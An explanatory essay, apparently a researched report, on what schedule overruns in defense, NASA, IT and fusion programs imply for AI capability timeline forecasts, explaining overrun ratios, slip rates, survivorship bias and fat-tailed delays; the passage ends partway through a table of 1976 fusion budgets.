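# What schedule slippage in large technology programs implies for AI timeline forecasts

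## What is schedule slippage, and why compare AI forecasts with it?

Schedule slippage occurs when a planned or predicted completion date moves later. A recent example is OCX, the ground software the US military ordered to run its newest GPS satellites. The Pentagon canceled OCX on April 17, 2026, some 15 years after the project began. By then, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Cancels $6B GPS Ground System Contract*, it was 10 years late and its estimated cost had risen from $3.7 billion to $6.27 billion.

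Forecasters and AI companies now publish dates for AI that could take over the work of software engineers or AI researchers, and some of those dates are only a year or so away. Some people argue from cases like this that, since weapons and satellites arrive years late, the AI dates will slip too, and anyone planning around them should push them back. Whether that argument holds depends a good deal on what kind of date each one is and on what "late" means.

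### Measuring lateness

A project is late or on time relative to a *baseline*, the officially recorded plan, so whether it counts as late can depend on which baseline is used. Suppose a government announces in 2010 that a rail line will open in 2015, replaces that plan in 2014 with one for a 2018 opening, and opens the line in 2018. The line is three years late against the first baseline and on time against the second. The Victorian Government's *International Major Infrastructure Projects Benchmarking Review* (2021), which covers 379 finished transport projects, hospitals, schools and prisons in 14 countries, uses the earliest public commitment as its baseline because that is the date the public remembers.

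The *overrun ratio* is the actual duration divided by the duration planned at the baseline, so a four-year plan that takes six years has a ratio of 1.5. OCX was 10 years late after about 15 years, which implies an original plan of roughly five years and a ratio of about 3 by the time the Pentagon gave up on it. *Cycle time* is the whole time from a program's start to its first usable capability. A program that plans for 12 years and takes 12 has a long cycle time but no slippage.

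For a date still in the future, the useful measure is the *slip rate*, the number of years the predicted date moves later per calendar year. If people in 2020 expect a machine in 2030, and by 2024 they expect it in 2032, the predicted date has moved two years later over four years, a slip rate of 0.5. The *remaining time*, meaning the predicted date minus the date of the prediction, has still shrunk from ten years to eight. At a slip rate of 1, the remaining time stays the same. The slip rate is negative when the predicted date moves earlier.

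A *base rate* is how often, or by how much, something happened in a set of past cases. In the Victorian review, about a third of the transport projects overran their schedules, which generally meant finishing more than six months late. The average overrun was 12 percent across all the transport projects and 35 percent among the late ones, so even within one study the base rate depends heavily on which projects are counted.

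The set of past cases is called the *reference class*, and its cases should be similar enough to the new one to help predict it. Choosing the class is harder than it sounds. In the same review, 53 percent of transport projects exceeded their cost estimates, but 82 percent of rail tunnels did, so the rail tunnel figure is more useful for forecasting the cost of a new rail tunnel.

Forecasting from a record of this kind is called taking the *outside view*, while the *inside view* works from the details of the case itself. If a team lists its tasks and adds up the times to get 24 months, it has taken the inside view. If similar projects took 1.5 times as long as planned, the outside view gives 36 months. *The C-BA method*, a 2025 paper by Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues on forecasting very large projects, describes one standard explanation for the gap. Under the *planning fallacy*, planners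 base their estimates on the best case even when they know that similar projects ran late. The usual remedy is *reference class forecasting*, which corrects a project's estimate using the distribution of errors in similar finished projects. But according to the studies reviewed in the paper, experts can reintroduce their own bias when they choose the class of similar projects.

### Four things called "a date"

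An *AI timeline forecast* is a date, or a probability distribution over dates, for when AI will reach a stated capability. The capability needs to be defined with some care. For example, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

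Forecasters can disagree widely about when AI will reach the same milestone, so there is no single forecast date to push back. In *AI Timelines*, a November 2023 discussion, three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on the question estimated how many years it would take before AI could automate 99 percent of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years, Ajeya Cotra's was 13 and Ege Erdil's was 40.

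The dates in circulation also differ in kind. OCX had a plan under which the contractor, RTX, was paid to deliver certain software by an agreed time, and the government could hold RTX to that agreement or cancel. The plan provides a baseline, so a delay counts as slippage in the strict sense.

A company's target is looser, since it only states what the company is trying to do. Managers may choose a target that is easy or hard to meet, and an outsider often can't tell which. In the fall of 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on time. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

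A forecaster's median is the date by which the forecaster thinks a milestone has a 50 percent chance of having arrived. No one has committed to meeting that date. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about half of milestones will arrive after their median dates, whereas a contractor who missed half of its deadlines would have to account for the delays.

People often confuse a scenario's most likely year, the mode, with the median. A forecaster might give 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, 10 percent to 2029 and 8 percent to 2030, and spread the other 47 percent thinly over the decades after that. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50 percent. Even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the milestone has an 80 percent chance of coming after the most likely year.

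Something close to this happened with *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. They wanted to tell a complete story because, as Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), they knew of no good scenario that tried to play events all the way through. While they were writing, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, they left the story in 2027 because that was still the single year Kokotajlo thought most likely "and because it would be annoying to change."

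Several newspapers later ran stories about an AI expert delaying the timeline for doom. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that these articles compared an old mode (the single most likely year) with newer figures of other kinds. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was December 2030. That is about three and a half years later than the scenario's 2027, which was a mode, but about two and a half years later than the earlier median of 2028. The forecast still slipped in those nine months, but a year of the apparent delay came from comparing a mode with a median.

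### The argument for moving AI dates later

Steve Newman made a version of the argument in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* (2025), an essay on why Newman's own timelines are substantially longer than the scenario's. One of its objections is Hofstadter's law, the programmers' joke that a job always takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Spelled out, the general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

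1. Large technology programs usually finish late.
2. Advanced AI is a large technology program.
3. AI dates are estimates of the same kind as program dates.
4. So AI dates should be moved later by a similar amount.

Evidence from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, supports the first premise. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that delays persisted across major defense programs, a sign of "overly optimistic time frames." It also found that the average time to deliver a capability had grown to over 12 years, though a long cycle time doesn't by itself prove that anything was late. But roughly two-thirds of the transport projects in the Victorian Government review did not overrun. The "usually" in the premise seems to be true of some kinds of program and false of others, and AI has more in common with software and spacecraft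 than with hospitals.

The evidence on the second premise concerns how AI gets built. OCX had one customer, one main contractor and a fixed specification, and its date applied only to that project. An AI forecast is normally about when *anyone* first reaches a capability, by any route. While RTX fell behind on OCX, Lockheed Martin upgraded the older ground system, which gave military users access to the new satellites' encrypted signals. The U.S. Space Force credits ten years of such incremental improvements to the old system. Part of the capability planned for OCX therefore arrived by another route, even though the project itself kept slipping until it ended. However, AI companies need data centers and electricity, and building those is an ordinary large program that can run late for the usual reasons.

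The third premise looks like the weakest, because a plan and a median behave so differently. It also has two other problems. First, AI forecasts often carry a condition that no contractor's plan has. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow down, the milestone will come later without making the forecast wrong. Second, forecasters may have already made the correction. In 2025 Lifland's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly stronger than Automated Coder, but Lifland chose a later personal median, 2030, to allow for unknown problems. Extending the 2030 date for the same reason would count those problems twice.

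Still, the comparison has some merit. *Planning Fallacy*, a short entry on the Alignment Forum, notes that more detailed plans tend to be more over-optimistic, and scenarios that narrate the future in order are among the most detailed forecasts. The targets companies set for their own work are also closer to program plans than median forecasts are.

Even if all three premises hold, "a similar amount" could mean almost any delay. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Using the end of that year as the forecast date puts it about 14 months after publication. An overrun ratio of 1.12, the average for the Victorian transport projects, moves the date to February 2028. OCX's ratio of 3 moves it to the spring of 2030. Adding OCX's ten-year delay instead of multiplying by its ratio gives the end of 2037. The result depends on the choice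 of reference class and on whether delay adds or multiplies, and the argument as stated specifies neither.

One reader commented on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that Hofstadter's law cancels out, because the forecast concerns how much AI speeds up research relative to what human researchers would have done by default. Suppose the work would take humans ten years and AI makes it go five times as fast, so it takes two. If hidden snags stretch the human figure to 15 years, the speed-up is still fivefold, but the work takes three years instead of two, a slip of the same proportion. The reply therefore holds for the forecast date only if the ten-year figure already includes the snags, for instance because it is based on how long comparable research actually took.

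### The argument from AI's own record

The opposing argument also takes the outside view, but uses past AI forecasts as its reference class. They are closer to the new case than warships or GPS software, and some of the best-known ones erred in the other direction, with progress coming faster than the forecasters had expected. If corrections should follow this record, AI timelines might need to move earlier or not at all.

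Cotra's Biological Anchors report, the landmark forecast of the early 2020s, centered on the 2050s for AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says this no longer seems plausible, even though most of the report's premises held up well. Cotra had already moved to 2040 by 2022. In July of that year, Lifland admitted he had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, two sets of exam-style questions used to test AI models, and moved his median for AGI from 2060 to about 2050. Kokotajlo's median moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to December 2030 by January 2026, or about five years earlier for each year that passed, which is a slip rate of about minus 5.

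The latest revisions have gone the same way. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI coding agents had improved faster than they expected. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, to calculate that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4 percent.

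AI might differ from construction here because surprises in research can speed up the work as well as delay it, while surprises on a building site, such as bad ground, nearly always cause delays. AI can also speed up the research that improves it.

This argument also has weaknesses. Moving a forecast earlier doesn't show that the milestone will arrive early, and none of those AGI medians has come due. Progress on MATH and MMLU did beat the forecasts, which makes it better evidence than the revised medians. The choice of period also matters. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved later, at a slip rate of about 3. Events during that period were slower than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the *pace ratio*, actual progress divided by the progress the scenario predicted for the same period, at about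 0.65, and later raised it to about 0.75. By November, Lifland and colleagues put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario.

Older predictions weren't clearly skewed toward being too early or too late either. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked experts' median dates for particular AI achievements, such as playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The dates were too early for six achievements and too late for six others.

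## How late do weapons, spacecraft and software projects run?

The argument for later AI forecasts starts from the claim that large technology programs usually finish late. The fullest public record for weapons and spacecraft comes from GAO, which reviews the Pentagon's costliest programs and NASA's largest projects every year. That record shows many delays, but it is easy to misread, and the number people quote from it most often does not measure delay.

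### Twelve years is a duration

GAO's July 2026 weapons assessment covers 75 major defense acquisition programs, which are generally those expected to cost over $1 billion to develop or over $4.5 billion to buy. GAO counts a program as having delivered when it reaches *initial operational capability*, which usually means some military units have the new system and can operate and maintain it. Of the 75 programs, 43 had delivered, taking an average of 132 months (11 years) from program start. Another 17 had not yet delivered and were expected to take 149 months on average. The other 15 had either no reported date or a classified one.

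GAO's average of "over 12 years" to deliver a capability is a cycle time, the total time a program takes, rather than a delay. Readers could easily confuse the two in, for example, an Army Times article that quotes the figure after opening by saying that new weapons aren't being delivered on time.

Cycle time and lateness can move in opposite directions. Suppose a navy has two programs, a submarine scheduled to take 12 years that takes 12, and a drone scheduled to take three years that takes six. The average cycle time is nine years, and half the programs are late. Without the submarine, the average would be six years, but all the programs would be late.

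The 12-year figure is also less certain than it looks. The average for the 43 programs that had delivered and the 17 that had not is about 137 months, or 11.4 years. So "over 12 years" seems to describe only the 17, and their average of 149 months is a prediction by the program offices. GAO expects that figure to rise.

### How often weapons dates move

GAO's June 2025 assessment gives the clearest count of actual slippage. Of 30 major programs that had not yet delivered, 24 had pushed back their expected delivery date since their first full estimate. Five of the six that hadn't slipped had entered the Pentagon's main acquisition process within the previous three years, so they had had little time to fall behind. Without those five, 24 of 25 had slipped.

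The figure of 24 out of 30 describes weapons now in development, and it probably overstates the chance that a newly started program will slip, because quick programs leave that group sooner than slow ones. The F-15EX fighter, for example, which is based on an existing aircraft, went from program start in September 2019 to initial capability in July 2024, so it was no longer among the 30. If the Pentagon started ten programs every year, each planned for five years, and half took five years and half took ten, then 25 punctual programs and 50 late ones would be under way at any moment. Late programs would make up two-thirds of the unfinished programs, even though they were only half of those started.

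The slips themselves run from months to more than a decade:

- The Air Force's new nuclear cruise missile lost four months to flight-testing problems, and officials still expect to meet the approved date of November 2030.
- The Navy's MQ-25 carrier drone is two and a half years late to initial capability.
- The newest version of the Navy's Arleigh Burke destroyer will reach initial capability roughly three years late, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026).
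- The StormBreaker glide bomb reached initial capability on its first Navy jet in January 2026, after more than five years of delays.
- The Pentagon finished the F-35 fighter's original development program in March 2024, over a decade later than planned, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026).

Auditors chose these cases because they thought them worth describing, so the average delay among them would be a poor estimate of the typical program's delay. Long delays are common in shipbuilding, though. As of February 2026, GAO counted eight major Navy shipbuilding programs that expected to deliver ships after the contracted date, and five had at least one ship running 42 or more months late.

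In 2025 the follow-on destroyers were as much as 41 months behind schedule, and about 13 months later they were as much as 55 months behind. If both figures are for the same ships, delivery slipped 14 months in about 13, a slip rate of almost 1.1, which left the ships slightly further from delivery than they had been in 2025.

In GAO's 2026 assessment, two programs officially delayed initial capability by about a year or more, down from six in the 2025 assessment. But GAO found eight more programs that had delayed the tests or production decisions leading up to initial capability without moving the capability date itself. The Columbia class submarine is officially six months late to initial capability, yet the program estimates that the first boat is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery. When earlier steps slip and the capability date stays put, the remaining work has to fit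 into less time, and the official date probably has to move eventually.

Managers can also keep a program on schedule by cutting work from it. The Air Force cut the planned flight tests of its hypersonic cruise missile from seven to five, and officials still told the auditors that the prototyping schedule had "effectively zero margin." If the program ends on time with five tests, it will be recorded as having no slippage, although the Air Force will have learned less than it planned to.

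### Late for which event, and against which plan?

A program can have several different delays at once. The contractor for the Space Force's newest missile-warning satellite completed it in January 2026, four months late. The Space Force had planned to launch it in late 2025, but other launches were already crowding the schedule, so the new date was October 2026 at the earliest. The satellite will therefore reach orbit most of a year late.

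The overrun ratio for Sentinel, the replacement for the Minuteman III nuclear missile, depends on which milestone is used. When the program entered development in 2020, the Air Force hoped for a first flight in 2023 and initial capability in 2029. The current targets are 2027 and the early 2030s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM to Have First Launch in 2027*. The planned three years to first flight have become seven, a ratio of 2.3. If the missile enters service in 2032, the planned nine years to initial capability will have become 12, a ratio of about 1.3. Both slips are three or four years, but the ratio is much larger for first flight because the original plan was shorter. Anyone who uses one program's overrun ratio to adjust another's schedule needs to know how far away the original date was.

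How late a program appears depends as much on which plan it is compared with as on which event is measured. The Navy is fitting a hypersonic weapon to its Zumwalt destroyers and plans a live firing for 2027. According to Breaking Defense, the auditors described that test as on track compared with the previous year's assessment but about two years later than earlier plans. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who sees only the annual update would conclude that nothing had slipped.

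### The programs that drop out

Average delivery times leave out some of the most troubled programs. GAO's average of just over 12 years excludes six programs that have withdrawn their delivery dates without setting new ones, mostly because long delays forced them to draw up new baselines. In 2025 the six included Sentinel, the Columbia submarine and the Constellation class frigate.

If the six programs without dates eventually set dates that give them an average cycle time of 15 years, adding them to the 17 programs with dates would raise the average from 149 months to 157. The 15 years is only an assumption, but the 149-month average is fairly certain to be too low, since programs usually lose their dates because they are running late.

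Cancelled programs drop out of the statistics entirely. Three programs reported in the latest assessment that they had been terminated or soon would be: the M-10 Booker, an Army combat vehicle, after more than seven years of development; the Constellation frigate, after more than five; and the GPS ground system OCX, after more than 13. GAO attributes all three terminations to long delays and development problems that the programs could not overcome, though the Army said it ended the M-10 to stop buying obsolete systems. The frigate program dropped out of the statistics in stages. It gave no initial capability date for the 2024 or 2025 assessment, and in November 2025 the Navy cut the planned class from 20 ships to two.

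When lateness itself gets programs canceled, an average of only the programs that delivered makes schedules look better than they are, which is called *survivorship bias*. Adding the canceled programs at their age when canceled makes the problem worse, because it counts each cancellation as a delivery. Including the M-10 at seven years, the frigate at five and OCX at 13 alongside the 43 programs that delivered would lower the average from 132 months to 130, because the M-10 and the frigate were canceled well before they reached that average.

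The sounder method is to record a canceled or unfinished program as having taken "at least" as long as it has run. Statisticians call such a record *censored*. Suppose five programs were each planned to take eight years. Three deliver after 9, 10 and 11 years, one is still running after 14, and the sponsor cancels the fifth after 13. The average for the three that delivered is 10 years. The median for all five is 11, because two delivered sooner and the other two ran longer without delivering. Nobody can calculate the average for all five, because the running program has no final duration yet and the canceled one never will.

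A canceled program can even appear to be ahead of schedule if judged only by its end date. The Navy ran its air-launched hypersonic anti-ship missile program under a special process meant to produce a working prototype or field a system within five years. The program finished that effort earlier than planned, GAO notes, but delivered no capability, and the Navy canceled it.

A program can also deliver hardware without delivering the capability it was meant to provide. Since 2018 the Army has tried three versions of an augmented-reality headset for soldiers, and the program produced nearly 10,000 units of the first two. Those units don't meet soldiers' needs, so the Army will store them, except for some it may use for testing. A study that counted the first delivery as the finish would record these headsets as a success, even though soldiers never got to use them.

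### NASA's moving total

NASA sets most of its baselines later in a project's life. According to GAO's *NASA* (2026), the agency had 36 major projects, each expected to cost more than $250 million. The 18 in development, the phase in which NASA builds and tests a design, had delays that added up to 14 years, though GAO's way of adding up delays produces some odd results.

The 14 years of delay average a little over nine months per project, but three projects account for about 9.5 of those years: the Orion crew capsule, an experimental quiet supersonic aircraft, and NISAR, a radar satellite built with India. The other 15 projects average under four months each, and two of them had only just reported their first estimates.

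The total also changes when projects finish and leave the list. It rose from 13.1 years in 2025 to 14 in 2026 because two projects that had beaten their schedules by a combined 12 months left the list and no longer offset other projects' delays. Otherwise, schedules improved by a net one month. Only two of the 18 projects reported new delays, of one month each, while a third, the space probe IMAP, launched three months earlier than expected.

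The same effect had worked in the other direction two years before, when the total fell from 20.9 years in 2023 to 14.5 in 2024. According to GAO's *NASA* (2024), the main reason was that the Space Launch System, NASA's giant Moon rocket, and the ground equipment that supports it had reached their first capability and left the list. Each project was four years late, so removing them cut eight years of delay. The total fell by only 6.4 years because the other changes added a net 1.6 years or so.

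The total will fall again in the next list, because Orion, the supersonic aircraft and NISAR have all flown and will drop off it. They account for about two-thirds of the current total, so NASA's record would appear to improve greatly even if the remaining projects made no progress.

Finished projects give a better idea of how late NASA runs, because their delays can't grow any more. The 2026 review includes six: the two that left the list a combined 12 months early, IMAP at three months early, Orion at three years late, NISAR at 34 months late and the supersonic aircraft at 45 months late. They average about 17 months late, but that isn't typical of any of them, since three were years late and the other three were a combined 15 months early. Six projects are also too few to rely on, particularly when they differ as much as Orion, a crewed spacecraft, and NISAR, a radar satellite.

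Annual figures understate how many projects are eventually delayed. Two of 18 projects reported a new delay in 2026, and at most three of 16 did in 2024, which together is about 15 percent of projects per year. If every project had that chance of a new delay each year, regardless of earlier delays, about 60 percent would slip at least once during a six-year development. The true share is probably lower, because the same few projects tend to slip repeatedly.

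### Setting the baseline late

A NASA project has no official baseline until a review called key decision point C, by which time the team should have finished its preliminary design and developed the new technology it needs. Of the 36 major projects, 17 had not reached that point, and one, the program that pays companies to fly astronauts, never set a baseline. None of those 18 can be officially late, however far their expected launch dates have moved. The Pentagon usually sets its baselines before design and development begin, a practice GAO criticizes. A weapons program and a spacecraft with identical histories could therefore have quite different official delays.

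A project's measured overrun depends on when its official launch date is set. Suppose engineers first hope to launch in year 8, learn more during preliminary design, and in year 3 set a formal baseline of year 10. The project launches in year 11. That is three years later than the early plan, for an overrun ratio of 11/8, or about 1.4. Measured from the formal baseline, the project is one year late. It took eight years from that point instead of the planned seven, so the ratio is 8/7, or about 1.1.

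Setting a baseline late is legitimate, and the forecast may well be more realistic because the team knows more by then. But an overrun ratio measured from a late baseline applies only to forecasts made with similar knowledge. It will give too small a correction for a date proposed before the design existed.

The baseline can also move after the project starts. NASA must set a new one when estimated development cost exceeds the original by 30 percent or more, and senior officials can order one for other reasons. NISAR's delay can therefore be measured in three ways from the GAO review. It launched in July 2025, more than two and a half years after its original baseline date, nine months after its revised one, and one month later than expected at the previous annual review. The supersonic aircraft flew more than three and a half years after its first baseline date and one year after its second.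 The delay from the first baseline is the relevant one for studying how far people's original expectations missed.

NASA's official delays also leave out slips that its schedule reserves absorb. NASA gives a project manager one schedule and promises the outside world a later one, and headquarters holds the time in between. NASA's lunar lander project, for example, has postponed two key demonstrations by more than a year without going past its official baseline. We should therefore expect a forecast without a reserve to miss by more than these official delays.

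NASA stopped or paused four of the 18 projects during the review period, so it is unknown how late they would have been. It canceled a project to demonstrate electric propulsion on aircraft, dropped the upgraded version of its Moon rocket, stopped work on the launch tower for that version, and paused its planned space station in lunar orbit. All four appear in the year's figures with no new schedule delay, although the tower's contractor was already behind schedule and GAO found that the rocket upgrade had one month of schedule reserve left.

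### Software and the fat tail

Some Pentagon software programs drop out of the record in a similar way. GAO's 2026 weapons assessment dropped two software-heavy military space programs because they had moved to a separate software process that the assessment did not cover. One of them, which develops GPS receivers, had switched after its suppliers needed more than the five years allowed for a prototype.

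The sample for business software is much larger. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, examined 1,471 information technology projects. In one project out of six, costs ran over by 200 percent on average, to three times the budget, and schedules by almost 70 percent. At that schedule ratio of about 1.7, a project planned for two years would take about three years and five months.

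The 70 percent is how late projects ran in the sixth of the sample that Flyvbjerg and Budzier picked out for its extreme cost overruns. A project that finished three years late but within budget wouldn't be in that group. People sometimes misquote the figure as the typical delay of a software project, or of a late one.

Still, a minority of projects can contribute a lot to an average. The one-sixth of the sample with 200 percent cost overruns adds about 33 percentage points to the average cost overrun of all 1,471 projects, whatever happened to the rest. The same sixth adds only about 12 points to the average schedule overrun. In these projects, at least, cost overruns were much larger than schedule overruns in percentage terms.

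A distribution in which rare, extreme cases carry this much of the average has a *fat tail*. Statisticians often describe one with a power law, whose key number is the tail parameter, written α (alpha). Let R be the overrun ratio. In the simplest version, where no project finishes early, the chance that a project exceeds some ratio r is

P(R > r) = r^(−α), for r of 1 or more.

A smaller α means a fatter tail. Doubling r divides the chance of exceeding it by 2^α, which is 8 when α = 3 but only 2 when α = 1, so extreme overruns become rare much more slowly at the lower value. The average ratio is α/(α − 1) when α is above 1 and infinite when α is 1 or below.

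| Tail parameter α | Median ratio | Chance of taking more than 2 times the plan | Chance of taking more than 3 times the plan | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.26 | 13% | 4% | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 35% | 19% | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 33% | Infinite |

An infinite average means that the average of a sample never settles as a researcher adds projects, even though every finished project has a finite cost. Every so often, a new project is large enough to pull the whole average up, so a bigger sample tends to give a higher average. The median does settle. With α at 1, half of all projects still cost no more than twice what was planned.

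*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) compares 11,011 projects of 23 types in these terms. Its infinite-mean result applies to cost, and there are good reasons to expect delays to behave differently. A sponsor can triple a project's spending in a year by hiring more people, but the time a project has taken grows by only one year each year. Sponsors also lose patience, and may cancel a project at twice its planned length, before it can run to ten times that length.

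The way researchers collect data also hides the longest delays. If a project began in 2015 with a three-year plan and the researcher stops collecting data in 2025, the longest duration the researcher can record is 10 years, or about 3.3 times the plan. Any project that takes longer is still unfinished and probably missing from the sample. A study of completed projects could therefore find a moderate tail for delays even if the true tail were much fatter. The cost result doesn't establish that software delays have an infinite average, but a sample of finished projects couldn't rule it out either.

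OCX is a useful check on the software numbers because it was mostly software and its overrun ratio reached about 3, far above the average of 1.7 for the cost outliers in the business sample. Any study limited to finished projects would also omit it.

### The records side by side

These records measure delay from different starting points, and different projects drop out of each, so their figures can't be combined into one typical delay. The Victorian Government's infrastructure review is included for comparison.

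| Source | Sample | Baseline | Typical delay | Tail | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, weapons, 2026 | 75 major programs | None; cycle time runs from program start | No average delay; 132 months to deliver for 43 programs, 149 expected for 17 | Individual slips from months to over five years | 15 programs with no public date; canceled and classified programs |
| GAO, weapons, 2025 | 30 programs yet to deliver | First full estimate | 24 of 30 had slipped | Six slipped by about a year or more in the past year alone | Programs that had already delivered, including quick ones |
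| GAO, NASA, 2026 | 18 projects in development | Set after preliminary design | About 9 months per project, 14 years in total | Three projects hold about 9.5 of the 14 years | 17 projects still in early design; slips absorbed by reserves; final delays of canceled projects |
| Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011 | 1,471 IT projects | Planned budget and schedule | The quoted figures describe only the cost outliers | One in six: cost up 200%, schedule up almost 70% | Projects that ran very late without extreme costs are not in that sixth |
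| *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, 2025 | 11,011 projects of 23 types | Estimated cost | Concerns cost, not time | Infinite-mean result for cost | An equivalent result for schedules |
| Victorian Government, 2021 | 379 finished infrastructure projects | Earliest public commitment | 12% on average for transport; about a third ran late | Late transport projects averaged 35% | Canceled and unfinished projects |

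## What happened to the predicted dates for fusion power?

Fusion power is probably the best-known technology that keeps missing its predicted dates. Most of those dates were forecasts of when a whole field would succeed, and no one had ordered a reactor for delivery by a certain year. They therefore resemble AI forecasts more than the schedules in GAO's reports do, such as the one for a submarine.

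A fusion reactor forces light atomic nuclei together, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and collects the energy this releases. The fuel has to be a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their nuclei, and the reactor must either confine it with magnetic fields or compress it suddenly. "Success" can mean several things. At *scientific breakeven*, the fusion reactions release as much energy as operators put into the fuel. At *ignition*, the reactions produce enough heat to keep themselves going. Net electricity is harder, because the plant has to generate more power than its own equipment uses. A commercial plant must also run reliably and sell its power at a price people will pay.

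These milestones can be decades apart. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, became the first to achieve ignition, with a shot that released about 1.5 units of fusion energy for each unit the lasers delivered to the target. But *Nuclear fusion is the tech that could power AI* (Becker, 2025) notes that the lasers draw roughly 100 times as much energy from the grid as they deliver. NIF's best shot by April 2025 released about 4 units for each unit delivered, which was still short of net electricity by a factor of about 25, before counting turbine losses. A power plant of this type would also need about one successful shot per second, while NIF had repeated its ignition result five times by May 2025.

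### The early promises

Physicists in the early 1950s had reason to be optimistic about fusion. They had built a fission reactor four years after discovering fission, and had developed the hydrogen bomb in less than three years. *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a history by the Washington think tank IFP, describes the Princeton physicist Lyman Spitzer's plan for three magnetic machines. Spitzer expected to know within four years whether controlled fusion was possible. If it was, the third machine, Model C, would reach 100 million degrees and would be running within a decade, in effect as a prototype power reactor.

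The plan relied on the particles in a plasma behaving independently, but they didn't. The first machine reached about half the temperature Spitzer expected, and the plasma leaked away far faster than predicted. Model C eventually reached one million degrees, a hundredth of its target.

The next well-documented forecast was more cautious. In February 1968 the fusion researcher David Rose said that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might take another 20 to 30 years to reach the power grid. Temming revisited the prediction in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*. Counting the full five years, Rose's range for grid power was 1993 to 2003. By the 1970s, physicists were joking that a reactor "was always just 20 years away."

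Rose's prediction failed. Spitzer's is harder to judge because the ten-year date applied only if the plasma turned out to be easy to confine. Spitzer assumed work would stop if it wasn't.

### The 1976 plan

The most detailed set of dates came from *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), published by the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), the agency then in charge of fusion. The plan set out five options, called Logics, each with a different level of funding and a different date for a *demonstration reactor*, a power station that companies could readily develop into commercial ones. When the plan came out, the fusion budget had been growing quickly. Congress had increased it from $33 million in 1972 to $166 million in 1976, according to *Starpower*, a congressional study of the program.

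| Option | Approach | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Basic research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | Not given | Not given |
| Logic II | Moderate growth, with new projects waiting for funds | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Logic III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $0.9 billion |
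| Logic V | Maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1.5 billion |

All amounts are in 1978 dollars, and each average is the total divided by the number of budget years. Logic IV would have finished 12 years before Logic II and cost less overall, because the government would have paid the laboratories' running costs for fewer years. Only Logic V, which rushed everything, would have cost much more.

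ERDA worked out Logic III most fully. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), a large machine at Princeton, would start in mid-1981. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber, a Soviet design that had produced the best results of the late 1960s. An ignition test machine would follow in 1985, an experimental reactor producing net electricity in 1991, and the demonstration reactor in 1998. The planners allowed for uncertainty in the physics. With the same aggressive funding, good experimental results would bring the demonstration reactor forward to 1995, and disappointing ones would push it back to 2005. If the results were bad enough, the planners would stop and reassess in 1982.

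In October 1980 President Carter signed a law calling for a 20-year, $20 billion effort that would produce a demonstration plant around 2000. But the energy crisis was ending, and the Reagan administration, which took office three months later, thought private companies should build new reactors. The government never carried out the law's provisions (Dean, 2004, *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*).

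The table below compares the plan's budgets with what Congress provided in three later years. The last column converts the actual budgets into 1978 dollars using consumer prices, so its figures are approximate.

| Budget year | Logic II | Logic III | Actual, in that year's dollars | Actual, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $413 million | $648 million | $469 million | about $295 million |
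| 1990 | $613 million | $746 million | $318 million | about $160 million |
| 1997 | $582 million | $703 million | $225 million | about $90 million |

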